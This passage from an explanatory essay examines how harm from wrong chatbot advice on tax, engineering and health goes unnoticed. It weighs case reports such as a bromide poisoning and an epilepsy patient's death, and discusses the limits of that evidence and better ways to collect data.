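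| How often a reader would find the error | Average wait until discovery or harm | Share found before harm |
|---|---|---|
| Every two weeks | 2 weeks | 96% |
| Every three months | 10 weeks | 80% |
| Every three years | 9 months | 25% |
| Never | 1 year | 0% |

Many professional errors resemble the bottom rows of this table. For example, a self-employed American who pays tax at 22% might claim a $5,000 deduction every year because a chatbot wrongly said it was allowed. The tax authority accepts the return without examining the deduction, which looks like confirmation. The debt grows by $1,100 a year. If an auditor finds the mistake after three years, the taxpayer owes $3,300 plus interest and perhaps a penalty. Unlike in the table, the auditor's discovery also triggers the harm, but more frequent audits would still help because less debt would have built up.

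If an engineer uses a chatbot's figure that overstates the strength of a roof beam, the roof may stand for decades until an unusually heavy snowfall brings it down. A second engineer who repeats the calculation before construction could find the error in a day, but one who checks only that the drawings are complete would miss it. After a collapse, investigators may identify the wrong figure but be unable to find out where the engineer got it.

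Patients often have no one to review the advice an AI gives them. Doctors can check only what they hear about, and the man who ate bromide did not at first report taking any medicine or supplement. Wan's doctors did not know about the schedule. Patients may therefore have to arrange a review themselves.

### What case reports can establish

A case report can show that a sequence of events happened and that one event could plausibly have led to the next. The bromide report documents the illness well, with a measurement of the poison, a known mechanism and a recovery as the poison left the body. The Swiss report has stronger evidence of the advice, because the doctors could read the conversation, but weaker evidence of harm, because the patient suffered no lasting damage. In Wan's case, the New York Times reviewed more than 270,000 messages, so a record of the advice exists, but the exact cause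 of her death is harder to establish.

The timing of Wan's death is weaker evidence than it seems, since the public heard about her because she died. Even if someone's risk of SUDEP were as high as 1% a year, the chance of dying in any particular four weeks would be only about 0.08%, so a death at the end of a four-week reduction looks very unlikely to be a coincidence when considered alone. But among 10,000 people with the same risk who discussed their medicines with a chatbot, about eight would die of SUDEP in any four weeks even if its advice had no effect. Wan's low drug level and the seizure-like symptoms she had beforehand are better evidence than the timing.

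Case reports also cannot show how common such harm is. OpenAI says that more than 300 million people ask ChatGPT about health and wellness every week, according to IBTimes UK. If one in a million of them came to serious harm each week, there would be more than 15,000 cases a year, and doctors and lawyers would write up very few of them. Even a rate a hundred times lower would produce more than enough cases to account for all those described here. The Uswitch poll surveyed a broader group, but it could count only people who believed a chatbot had misled them.

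Published cases probably overrepresent unusual injuries as well. Doctors now see bromide poisoning so rarely that this case was worth a report. Someone who damages their kidneys by taking somewhat too much of a common painkiller on a chatbot's advice looks like many other patients, so doctors may not ask why they took that dose. The bromide patient mentioned ChatGPT only after he had begun to recover. If he had died or forgotten about it, his doctors would have recorded poisoning by a substance bought on the internet, with no mention of ChatGPT.

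Finally, one person's history cannot show how they would have fared without AI. The man who ate bromide might have found the same substitution on a website. The Swiss patient's doctor had reassured him, and he strongly wanted to stay at home. Winters had spent years searching the internet about his symptoms before he used ChatGPT. Wan might have reduced her dose on her own, perhaps faster, or she might have asked Poolos, who would have refused. Presumably some people also went to hospital in time because a chatbot told them to, and they would have no reason to file a lawsuit.

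Eichenberger and colleagues suggest that doctors consider AI when they ask where patients get their health information. Hospitals could ask everyone who arrives with a suspected stroke when the symptoms began, whom or what they consulted, and how long they then waited, and record the answers. People who consulted a chatbot may differ from those who called a doctor, so any comparison of their delays would need to allow for age, severity and how worried they were at the start. The data would include patients who came to hospital early on a chatbot's advice as well as those who waited at home because of it.
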